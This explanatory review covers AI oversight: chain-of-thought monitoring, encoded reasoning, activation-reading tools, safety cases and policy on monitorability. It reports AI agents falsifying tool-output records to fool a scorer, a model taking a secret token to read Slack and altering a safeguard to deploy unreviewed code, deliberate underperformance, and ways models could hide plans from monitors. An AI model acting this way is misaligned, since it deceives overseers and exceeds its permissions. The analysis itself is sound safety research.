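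Written reasoning is fairly reliable evidence of rises like these, because a model that became less open in its reasoning would appear to misbehave less often. A fall would have been much harder to interpret, since it could reflect either less misbehaviour or less openness.

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if the transcripts showed obvious cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied contained false records of what a tool had returned. All the falsifications they saw were small trials that were easy to notice.

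Yet the agents described these attempts openly in their chains of thought. In this respect, their reasoning was a more reliable record than the action log, although people usually expect the opposite.

The incident is close to a natural test of whether models encode their reasoning when they have something to hide, and the reasoning that investigators read was mostly plain. But the result may not apply to other cases. The agents had no reason to disguise their reasoning if they expected the scorer to check only their commands and outputs. They were also mostly trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Investigators also relied heavily on the reasoning to find deception, so they were less likely to find any that the agents had not written down.

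An independent check on the models' reasoning would have helped, but Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no sign in either report that anyone had examined the models' internal activity. METR could not run the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

### Monitoring after the incident

OpenAI now monitors all staff and customer use of Astra in which the model can run tools. The monitor receives the whole trajectory, including the instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power.

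OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor would catch many highly destructive acts even without seeing the model's reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to detect. If a model does poor work on a safety experiment, for example, its actions may not show whether it tried and failed or wasn't trying.

Under the plan OpenAI adopted after the incident, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the responder can end the experiment. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

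This could leave up to an hour between an alarm and a pause. A pause that late could still interrupt a project that takes days, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not stop a single destructive command.

OpenAI evaluates its internal system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and runs red-team exercises in which testers try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are useful test cases, but they are a biased sample because somebody had to notice them first. A monitor could catch all of them and still be poor at catching incidents that people miss.

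### Replaying 54,000 coding tasks

Monitoring real use can't easily show whether a new model behaves better than an old one, because people give the two models different work. OpenAI avoided this problem in its simulation with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned earlier, by giving both models the same tasks, taken from its employees' past use of its coding agent, Codex.

For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had the model write a new final turn. Another model supplied the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. A monitor then graded the severity of the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 means behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

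The level-3 examples that OpenAI published look more like overreach than plotting. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. In another, it changed a safeguard so that it could deploy code from an unreviewed branch. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

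Minor problems were much more common. Astra received level-1 or level-2 flags on 13.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.5%, although Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed a judge model the original and simulated versions of a task, the judge model picked Astra's simulated version as the original 42.6% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if the two had been impossible to tell apart.

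This method works well for comparing how two models behave in ordinary work. It is less suited to finding a model that waits for an opportunity, because each model wrote only one turn per task and could not develop a plan over several sessions.

### What a clean record proves

Neither model received a level-4 flag in the simulation. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the monitor was to notice such a case.

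Suppose that a monitor reads n traces (records of a model's reasoning and actions) and finds nothing. If a fraction p of the traces is harmful, and the monitor catches each harmful trace with probability s, the chance of finding nothing is

(1 − p × s)^n

The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. If harm were any more common, the monitor would have caught at least one case more than 95% of the time. When p × s is small, the bound is roughly

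p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 50,000 traces with nothing found, the results are:

| Share of harmful traces the monitor catches | 95% upper bound on harmful traces |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| Unknown | No useful bound |

Even at the lowest of these figures, 0.006%, a company whose agents ran ten million sessions a month could have 600 harmful ones. If nobody knows the monitor's sensitivity, it could be close to zero, and the monitor would then report little or no misbehavior however often it occurred.

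Testers can estimate a monitor's sensitivity by planting cases they know to be harmful. If they plant 30 cases and the monitor catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of cases like those. OpenAI has used synthetic cases to check that its monitor can raise a level-4 flag. But if the planted plans are in plain English, the estimate doesn't apply to coded plans. Testers could plant plans in codes they invent, but a model might develop a different code.

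This is why monika_j and Hobbhahn make capability a separate claim in their proposed scheme for outside evaluators. They want evaluators to test whether monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment" if one occurred, which can't be inferred from a record without alarms.

Level 4 is probably the grade most vulnerable to encoded reasoning. A single bad action can be enough for a level-3 flag, but evidence that it is part of a broader plan would often come from the chain of thought. If the plan were unreadable, a level-4 case might be graded 3, or not flagged at all if the action looked harmless.

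A code would also make the monitor's misses depend on one another, as in the ten-step example at the start. Suppose a developer initially gives a model a 90% chance of being harmless, an 8% chance of often misbehaving openly, and a 2% chance of misbehaving in a code the monitor can't read. A long clean record almost rules out open misbehaviour. The chance that the model is harmless rises to about 98%, but the chance that it uses a code also rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. The developer is right to feel safer overall, but the record doesn't help distinguish a harmless model from one with a working code.

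The bound also applies only to situations like those in the sample. In another test, Astra never attacked two decoy services planted near very hard cybersecurity problems, and OpenAI similarly warns that this result is limited evidence about other tasks.

### Translating internal activity into text

A monitor that reads the network's activations might catch some cases that a text monitor always misses. OpenAI uses such monitors, called probes, as the first layer of its internal system, but a probe detects only what somebody trained it to detect. Newer tools translate internal activity into words, so a reader can also notice things nobody thought to look for.

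Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool, which they developed at Anthropic. It uses two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the model's internal state at one point and describes it in words. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the internal state:

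internal state → description → rebuilt state

Training rewards the verbaliser and the reconstructor for making the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original. If the description omits something the reconstructor can't guess, the rebuilt state matches the original less closely, so the verbaliser learns to include more of what the state contains.

The researchers used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and other methods supported the findings. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translation tool did better than those using other methods.

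A good match between the states doesn't guarantee an accurate description, because training rewards the pair for rebuilding the state and does not directly reward faithful or understandable descriptions. In principle, the two networks could develop a private code, in which an innocent-looking phrase carries information that the reconstructor uses but a human reader would miss. The tool would then have the same problem of encoded reasoning that it was meant to solve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is encouraging, but descriptions can be informative on average and still mislead about an important detail.

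A description could also leave out a plan without increasing the error much. Suppose 95% of the variation in the billing agent's internal state concerns the repair and 5% concerns copying the customer records. A description that covered the repair perfectly and left out the theft would miss only 5% of the variation.

Other tools translate activations more directly. One of them, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a network's internal state affect its later processing, and uses the average effect to turn the state into a list of related words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. It groups similar internal states, gives less weight to groups that produce poor readings, and filters out words that seem spurious. Filtering makes the list easier to read, but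 it might also remove words that would show a model is reasoning in code. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted effort from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says the prospect of less readable models makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

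Any monitor that translates a model's internal states into text faces a problem of scale. A 100-layer network that processes 10,000 tokens produces a million internal states, one for each layer at each token. Translating them all would produce far more text than the original reasoning, and a person or another model would have to read it. If a plan showed up in only 20 of those states and a monitor translated 1,000 at random, there would be about a 2% chance that the sample included any of the 20. Probes need much less computation, so a company could use them to choose which states to translate.

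### Whether a code would show inside the network

There is good reason to hope that activations would reveal encoded reasoning. Suppose the billing agent writes about test files as a code for the next step in copying customer records. To choose the right words, the network probably has to represent that step before encoding it. When it later reads its notes, it has to recover the step to act on it. A tool that read the internal state at either point might find the step in a recognisable form, even if nobody could decode the text.

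The hope is strongest for codes that a model translates to and from ordinary reasoning, such as a cipher learned late in training. A model that had used a code for longer might learn to work directly with the coded terms, as people who become fluent in a foreign language often stop translating each sentence into their own. Its internal state would then contain the plan, but a tool based on ordinary language might not recognise it.

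The tools also depend on regularities in how networks represent ideas. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) gives the example of treating each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and notes that researchers would need new methods if this stopped working for much more capable models. Training could also weaken the tools. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe found signs of deception, the model might learn to represent deception in a way the probe did not detect, just as models have learned to leave cheating out of their written reasoning.

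A clean reading of the activations therefore has the same weakness as a clean chain of thought. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic about using these tools to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

Even a monitor with modest sensitivity would help if that sensitivity were known. If an activation monitor known to catch 30% of encoded plans found none in 50,000 representative traces, the upper bound on the share of traces containing such plans would be about 0.02%, whereas a text monitor that couldn't read the code would give no bound. Researchers could start measuring sensitivity on models with planted codes, such as the ones Anwar and colleagues trained to reason about coin flips in code words. Because the meaning of each code word is known, researchers could check how often a translation tool recovers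 it when a reader of the text does not.

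## Expert judgement on how far safety can rest on readable reasoning

Experiments on current models can't settle which of today's safeguards will still work on future models, so developers also have to rely on judgement. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report, on a literature review, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities.

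### How oversight could weaken

The AISI researchers use "oversight" to include testing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. They found that current oversight methods depend on properties that AI systems happen to have today, and that many of these are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. They identified more than twenty ways they could erode. The table summarises the main concerns.

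| Source of evidence | How it helps now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Tells a monitor more than any other source | Reasoning that stays inside the network, or text that misleads the AI monitors reading it |
| Actions | Reveal harm when the harmful act is obvious | Tasks that people find hard to understand or check |
| Tests before release | Can reveal unwanted abilities and aims | Models that recognise a test and behave differently |
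| Memory | Current systems store memories as text | Memories stored as numbers, or networks that keep learning between sessions |
| Internal activations | Companies have begun to use simple probes in products | Internal concepts that drift away from human ones |
| Training for honesty | Could lead models to admit misbehaviour | Honesty that doesn't carry over from training to real use |

The researchers rated each pathway for likelihood and severity, as Taylor explains in a summary on LessWrong. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. Problems get the highest severity rating if they would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback.

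These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, informed by the interviews, so "likely" doesn't mean that 55–75% of the experts agreed. AISI says some of the pressures are already visible, such as models increasingly recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. It says architectures that reason in hidden internal states would severely weaken monitoring if developers adopted them.

Many pathways that are each unlikely could together make it likely that oversight weakens. Twenty independent pathways with a 10% chance each would give an 88% chance that at least one occurred. But the pathways overlap, because a single change of architecture could trigger several. If they all occurred together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be 10%. One failure also matters less if other sources of evidence remain. This is why Taylor wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods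 are likely to fail at the same time and for the same reasons.

Taylor personally thinks oversight is "pretty decent" for now. Models that deliberately do something bad can usually be caught, but Taylor suspects that researchers may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

### What 25 interviews can establish

Interviews are a good way to find problems that nobody has tested yet. People who work at AI companies may know about plans and failures that never appear in papers. Interviews can also show where well-informed people disagree, which helps researchers decide what to test next.

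They are much weaker evidence about how likely a problem is. Experts in a small field read the same papers and often work together, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors in n experts' estimates have a correlation of r, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent experts:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 25 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent experts is about three. The same caution applies to agreement between documents. For example, Joseph Bloom of AISI co-wrote both *Loss of Oversight* and the 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, so the two are not fully independent support for the idea that monitorability is fragile.

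Expert judgement also depends on which experts are asked. People who study oversight may worry about it more than other AI researchers do, while people at AI companies may have reasons to be optimistic about their employers' methods. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

AISI's December measurements suggest that the forecasts in *Loss of Oversight* were right about the direction of change but sometimes underestimated its speed. Seven months is a short track record, but a developer who relies on such forecasts should leave some margin for faster change.

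### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason without text will become dominant. If they do, encoded text will matter much less, because models will write out little of their reasoning. Davies and Bearman think companies may have a strong commercial incentive to switch, since reasoning without words could be cheaper and more capable. Schulz notes that ordinary chatbots led the field for only about two years before reasoning models overtook them. But Schulz also points out that companies might not use the best-performing design if it is harder to make safe, either by choice or because a government forbids it.

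Experts also disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions, together with control measures such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. If it is, a developer can tolerate unreadable reasoning; otherwise, the developer needs stronger evidence before release that the model is aligned. AISI holds that action monitoring provides a minimum level of oversight but is not sufficient by itself.

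How far safety can rest on readable reasoning probably depends on the work the model is doing. If a model deletes a database, a monitor can detect the deletion without reading any reasoning, and the company can restore the data from a backup. If a model deliberately does safety research badly, there is no suspicious action to block, and people may rely on the results for months.

The experts also disagreed about honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave. Misbehaviour in a honeypot reveals something about the model, though the model may have thought the situation was fictional. If the model doesn't misbehave, it may be well behaved or may have recognised the trap. Readable reasoning helps distinguish these cases, so encoded reasoning would also make honeypots less informative.

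Many of the experts thought that training models to be honest and open could, with enough effort, become a central part of oversight as models rely less on written reasoning. But they disagreed about whether the openness would last outside training, since a model might behave well in training only because it recognises that it is being trained.

Experts also disagreed about how far models develop concepts that people don't have. If such concepts are common, some reasoning may be hard to read even when the model isn't hiding anything. Translating it into ordinary words could also lose the part that matters.

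### A safety case with two premises

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer must state each assumption so that others can challenge it separately. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, and says it has so far relied partly on the chain of thought to provide it.

Schulz's version, introduced earlier, has two premises:

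- **Inability:** the model cannot cause a catastrophe without using its chain of thought.
- **Visibility:** a monitor would catch any reasoning in the chain of thought that made a catastrophe possible.

Schulz's example is a model that might copy itself off a company's servers. The developer would have to show that the model can't do this without writing out its reasoning about how to do it, and that the monitor flags such reasoning.

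The safety case needs both premises to be true, so uncertainty about them adds up. A developer who is 95% confident in each can conclude only that there is at least a 90% chance that both are true. If either is false, the safety case no longer gives a reason to expect safety, though a catastrophe might still not happen, because the model may not try to cause one.

Schulz describes two ways to use the argument. In a control case, monitoring continues while people use the model and stops the model when dangerous reasoning appears. In a trustworthiness case, monitoring happens during intensive testing before release, and finding no bad intentions is evidence that the model can be trusted afterwards.

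### Encoded reasoning and the inability premise

Testing the inability premise means measuring what a model can do without written reasoning, and Schulz warns that this measurement can be too high or too low. A test that lets the model reason in its answer overstates what it can do without written reasoning, which makes the developer too cautious.

The opposite error, underestimating the model, is more dangerous. A test that demands an immediate answer removes the extra computation that even meaningless tokens allow, so the model could look less capable than it will be in use. A model could also do badly on purpose. Schulz therefore wants testers to find the best performance a model can achieve without meaningful text, which may mean letting it write filler.

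Encoded reasoning makes the inability premise much less useful, though not false, since the model still has to write its reasoning down. Showing that a model depends on its text matters because the text must then contain something for the monitor to find. If the text is in a code, the model can pass every test showing that it needs to write out dangerous reasoning, and the monitor can still miss that reasoning.

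The premise becomes false as models get better at reasoning without writing, and the tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that they have improved fast. A developer could respond by dropping from this safety case the dangerous tasks that models can now do without writing out their reasoning, and covering those tasks with other safeguards. The case would then cover fewer dangers as models improved.

### Encoded reasoning and the visibility premise

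The visibility premise is the one that encoded reasoning directly threatens. To defend it, a developer must show that the model can't hide dangerous reasoning in its text. How convincing this is depends on how hard testers try to make the model hide it. Research that Schulz cites found that models became better at evading monitors as researchers gave them more help, and could evade them completely after enough training.

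For a control case, Schulz argues that testers must give the model every kind of help a prompt could contain. A model in wide use will eventually read descriptions of how to hide reasoning, including research papers, so an ability that appears only with such help still counts. A trustworthiness case can be less strict because its monitor only has to work during testing, where the developer can keep those descriptions away from the model or give them to the monitor too.

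This makes the trustworthiness case easier to test, but a mistake in it is worse than a mistake in a control case. If a model hides its aims during testing, the developer may reduce monitoring afterwards and lose later chances to notice. A control case at least keeps the monitor running, and the developer can improve it or add one that reads activations.

Training is harder to account for, because enough training against a monitor can produce hidden reasoning. The developer has to argue that ordinary training never pushed the model nearly as hard toward hiding its reasoning. Schulz calls a rigorous comparison of these two training pressures an open problem. The developer must also rule out that the model is only pretending to fail the tests, and there is no reliable way to do this yet.

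The case can still hold if a model reasons in code, provided the developer can translate it. Schulz would even accept designs that reason without words, as long as some method turned their internal states into readable text. The visibility premise would then apply to the translation, and the developer would need evidence that the translation doesn't leave out dangerous reasoning.

A stronger AI might also be able to read text that people and weaker models can't. But the developer would then have to trust that AI's account of what the text says. Schulz points out that the argument may become a deference case, which is the hardest kind to make because it requires showing that the AI is competent and trustworthy.

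Readable reasoning is harder to rely on in multi-agent systems, even when the agents don't hide their reasoning in a code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that planning can be spread over several agents, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. Each agent's text could be readable and look harmless, and only someone who read all the agents' text together would see the plan.

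Reviewers have criticised a safety case for taking oversight for granted. In it, Google DeepMind argued that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims deceptively. The company assumed that people would oversee its internal AI systems at least as well as they oversee human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the counter-argument that this assumption was "asserted, not demonstrated".

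The counter-argument is that human oversight hasn't always prevented severe harm in powerful organisations, and oversight of AI may well be weaker. People can't keep up with output that grows much faster than their capacity to review it, and they tend to check less as they trust a system more. If AI also helps write the monitors and logging systems, a model might be able to weaken the safeguards meant to monitor it. Schulz's case is open to the same criticism. A developer would have to show that its monitor works under real conditions, and continue to show this as those conditions change.

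### Useful but fragile

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues wanted developers to add monitoring of readable reasoning to other safety methods and to avoid losing the ability to do so by accident. They did not claim that readable reasoning could make AI safe by itself. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a company whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. A company that wanted to use an architecture without readable reasoning should at least document the decision.

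Korbak and colleagues thought a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability, for example if directly training the reasoning made the text slightly less informative but greatly improved the model's behaviour. They warned that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form might rule out better safety methods.

Developers have no clear rule for how much monitorability to give up. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much is enough to rely on, and that a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is good enough. A monitor that raises many false alarms could still be useful if having the model try again takes few resources, while an accurate monitor may fail against a model that is trying to evade it.

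*Loss of Oversight* goes further by recommending that developers keep the most informative and fragile evidence out of training altogether, so that they have an independent check on whether training worked. It also recommends that they forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". Such a forecast would have been useful in spring 2026, when a safety case could still have assumed that models could do only a few minutes' work without writing out their reasoning.

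Keeping evidence out of training seems to conflict with training a model to be more open, as Anwar and colleagues did. The conflict is smaller if the developer keeps only the monitors out of training, and not the reasoning text, since those researchers didn't use a monitor in the reward. But their training still changed the reasoning, so it was no longer evidence unaffected by training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which has a language model grade how legible and complete written reasoning is, recommends against training on its scores because they could rise without the reasoning becoming more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it.

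### The case against relying on it

One can accept everything Korbak and colleagues say and still conclude that readable reasoning was never a sound long-term basis for safety. By their own account, monitoring may stop working on more advanced models that understand their situation, and those are the models for which control matters most. Monitoring also depends on a technical limitation that companies are trying to overcome for commercial reasons. Schulz cites Barez and colleagues, who concluded that the chain of thought can't be treated as ground truth about what happens in a model.

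Relying more heavily on monitoring might make it less reliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of "adaptation pressure", where agents whose goals conflict with an overseer's rules have a reason to communicate in secret codes. For this to happen, the agents need some way to adapt, such as training or experience of being blocked. A monitor should create less of this pressure if it only alerts people and its verdicts never affect training.

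On this view, safety should rest mainly on either alignment or action monitoring. Alignment would remove a model's reason to hide anything, but readable reasoning is currently some of the best evidence developers have about whether a model is aligned, so alignment would be harder to check if the reasoning became unreadable. Action monitoring doesn't depend on readable reasoning, but as already described, it is weak against subtle harm.

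AISI also judges that tools for reading activations are not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. So developers need not give up readable reasoning now, even if the sceptics are right about the long term. A safeguard that lasts only a few more years could still help catch early failures of the methods meant to replace it. The sceptical argument is more convincing as a reason not to make a safety case that fails completely when the reasoning becomes unreadable.

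### Who pays to keep reasoning readable

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), treat the problem as one of coordination. Everyone might be better off if companies kept reasoning readable, but a company that did so alone could lose to competitors with cheaper models. Delaney and colleagues call a developer's cost of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax", and argue that the right policy depends on how this cost compares with the benefits to society.

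To see why, suppose that each time one of two companies switches to unreadable reasoning, both end up 2 points worse off through accidents and lost trust. The company that switches also gains commercially.

| Gain from switching | What happens without coordination | What could keep reasoning readable |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Neither company switches | Nothing more is needed |
| Between 2 and 4 | Both switch, and both end up worse off | An agreement that each can verify |
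| More than 4 | Both switch, and both end up better off | A legal requirement, if the risk to others justifies one |

With a gain of 3, a company that switches alone ends up 1 point better off than before, and its competitor ends up 2 points worse off. If both switch, each ends up 1 point worse off. Nobody outside the companies knows which row describes the real market, and the answer may change as unreadable designs improve.

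Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. Whatever the size of the monitorability tax, they recommend that companies publish monitorability results, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers work on monitoring new architectures in case the current ones fall out of use.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, endorsed voluntary norms in an issue brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and use them in design decisions. It also recommends that, "all else equal", they avoid training the reasoning to look nice and prefer architectures that need text for long reasoning until other methods offer as much insight. The Forum adds that other considerations may override these recommendations. A company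 could therefore accept all of them and still release a less monitorable model because it performed better.

### Making companies report

Davies and Bearman propose regular disclosure, with each new model or every quarter. They considered 21 possible measures and chose five:

1. access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
2. how easily a person can follow the reasoning
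3. how faithful it is, using several kinds of test
4. how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
5. how much the reasoning improves on monitoring actions alone

Their audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fully report the last of these but only partly report the other four.

They argue that disclosure would take little extra work, because companies already publish safety reports on their models. It would also let each company see whether its competitors were preserving monitorability, which should make it more willing to accept the downsides of doing the same. But they accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee anything. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, drew heavy criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

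Companies have reason to resist giving outsiders raw reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. Several developers have already given METR access to raw reasoning for a pilot risk assessment. Anthropic has said that it would generally try to share highly relevant details of its architectures with outside evaluators, but that leaks are a serious risk.

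The proposal lets companies choose their own tests, partly to make it harder for them to optimise for a particular benchmark, but this means their results will stay hard to compare. Combining a few shared tests with others that companies don't see in advance might be a better compromise.

The five measures would also give limited warning of encoded reasoning. Reasoning written in a good code would score well for readability, and a model that wrote openly during tests would score well on the others. The proposal includes tests that reword the reasoning, but those can miss codes that survive rewording. Outside access is probably the most valuable item here, because researchers could look for codes that the company's own tests were not designed to find.

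Other proposals would put more of the burden on developers. According to Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan want companies to show that any move away from written reasoning does not reduce monitorability. Both co-authored the 2025 position paper, which asked only that companies consider monitorability and document their decisions. Under the stricter rule, uncertainty would count against the new design. This would offer more protection if companies followed it, but it could delay designs that turned out to be harmless. Companies that followed it would also be at a disadvantage against any that didn't.

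### Reporting duties and legal accountability

Some of this reporting is becoming an obligation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the code turns the 2025 paper's request for monitorability reporting into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. This gives a regulator information it can act on, but the duty to report does not require developers to keep their models monitorable. A filing also reassures competitors less than publication would, unless the regulator makes the results public.

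In the United States, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) points out that state laws require companies to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. This matters because investigators can't use a model's chain of thought, even a readable one, if nobody saved it.

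*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of scrutiny. O'Keefe and Winter wrote it after a series of incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that an Anthropic agent sent to a police department. Winter advised the European AI Office on the code of practice, according to LawAI, the legal research institute that Winter directs.

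The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the accountability argument. The agents' reasoning showed why they took the actions recorded in the logs, and the reason can affect who should be responsible. If an agent misread an ambiguous instruction, the person who wrote it may be partly at fault. If the agent knowingly broke a rule to get a better score, the developer's training is a more likely cause. Without readable reasoning, a court or regulator would have more trouble telling these cases apart, and a company could more easily claim that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

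A law could make companies responsible for harm regardless of their models' reasoning, so accountability doesn't depend entirely on that reasoning being readable. Such a law would also give companies a financial reason to keep the reasoning readable if doing so helped prevent accidents.

Routinely using models' written reasoning as evidence in lawsuits against companies could also backfire, because companies might train the reasoning to look safe. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing reasoning to users because legal and reputational risks might create the same pressure. A law requiring companies to keep the reasoning would therefore work better alongside a ban on training it to look innocent, and inspectors would need access to training records to enforce that ban.
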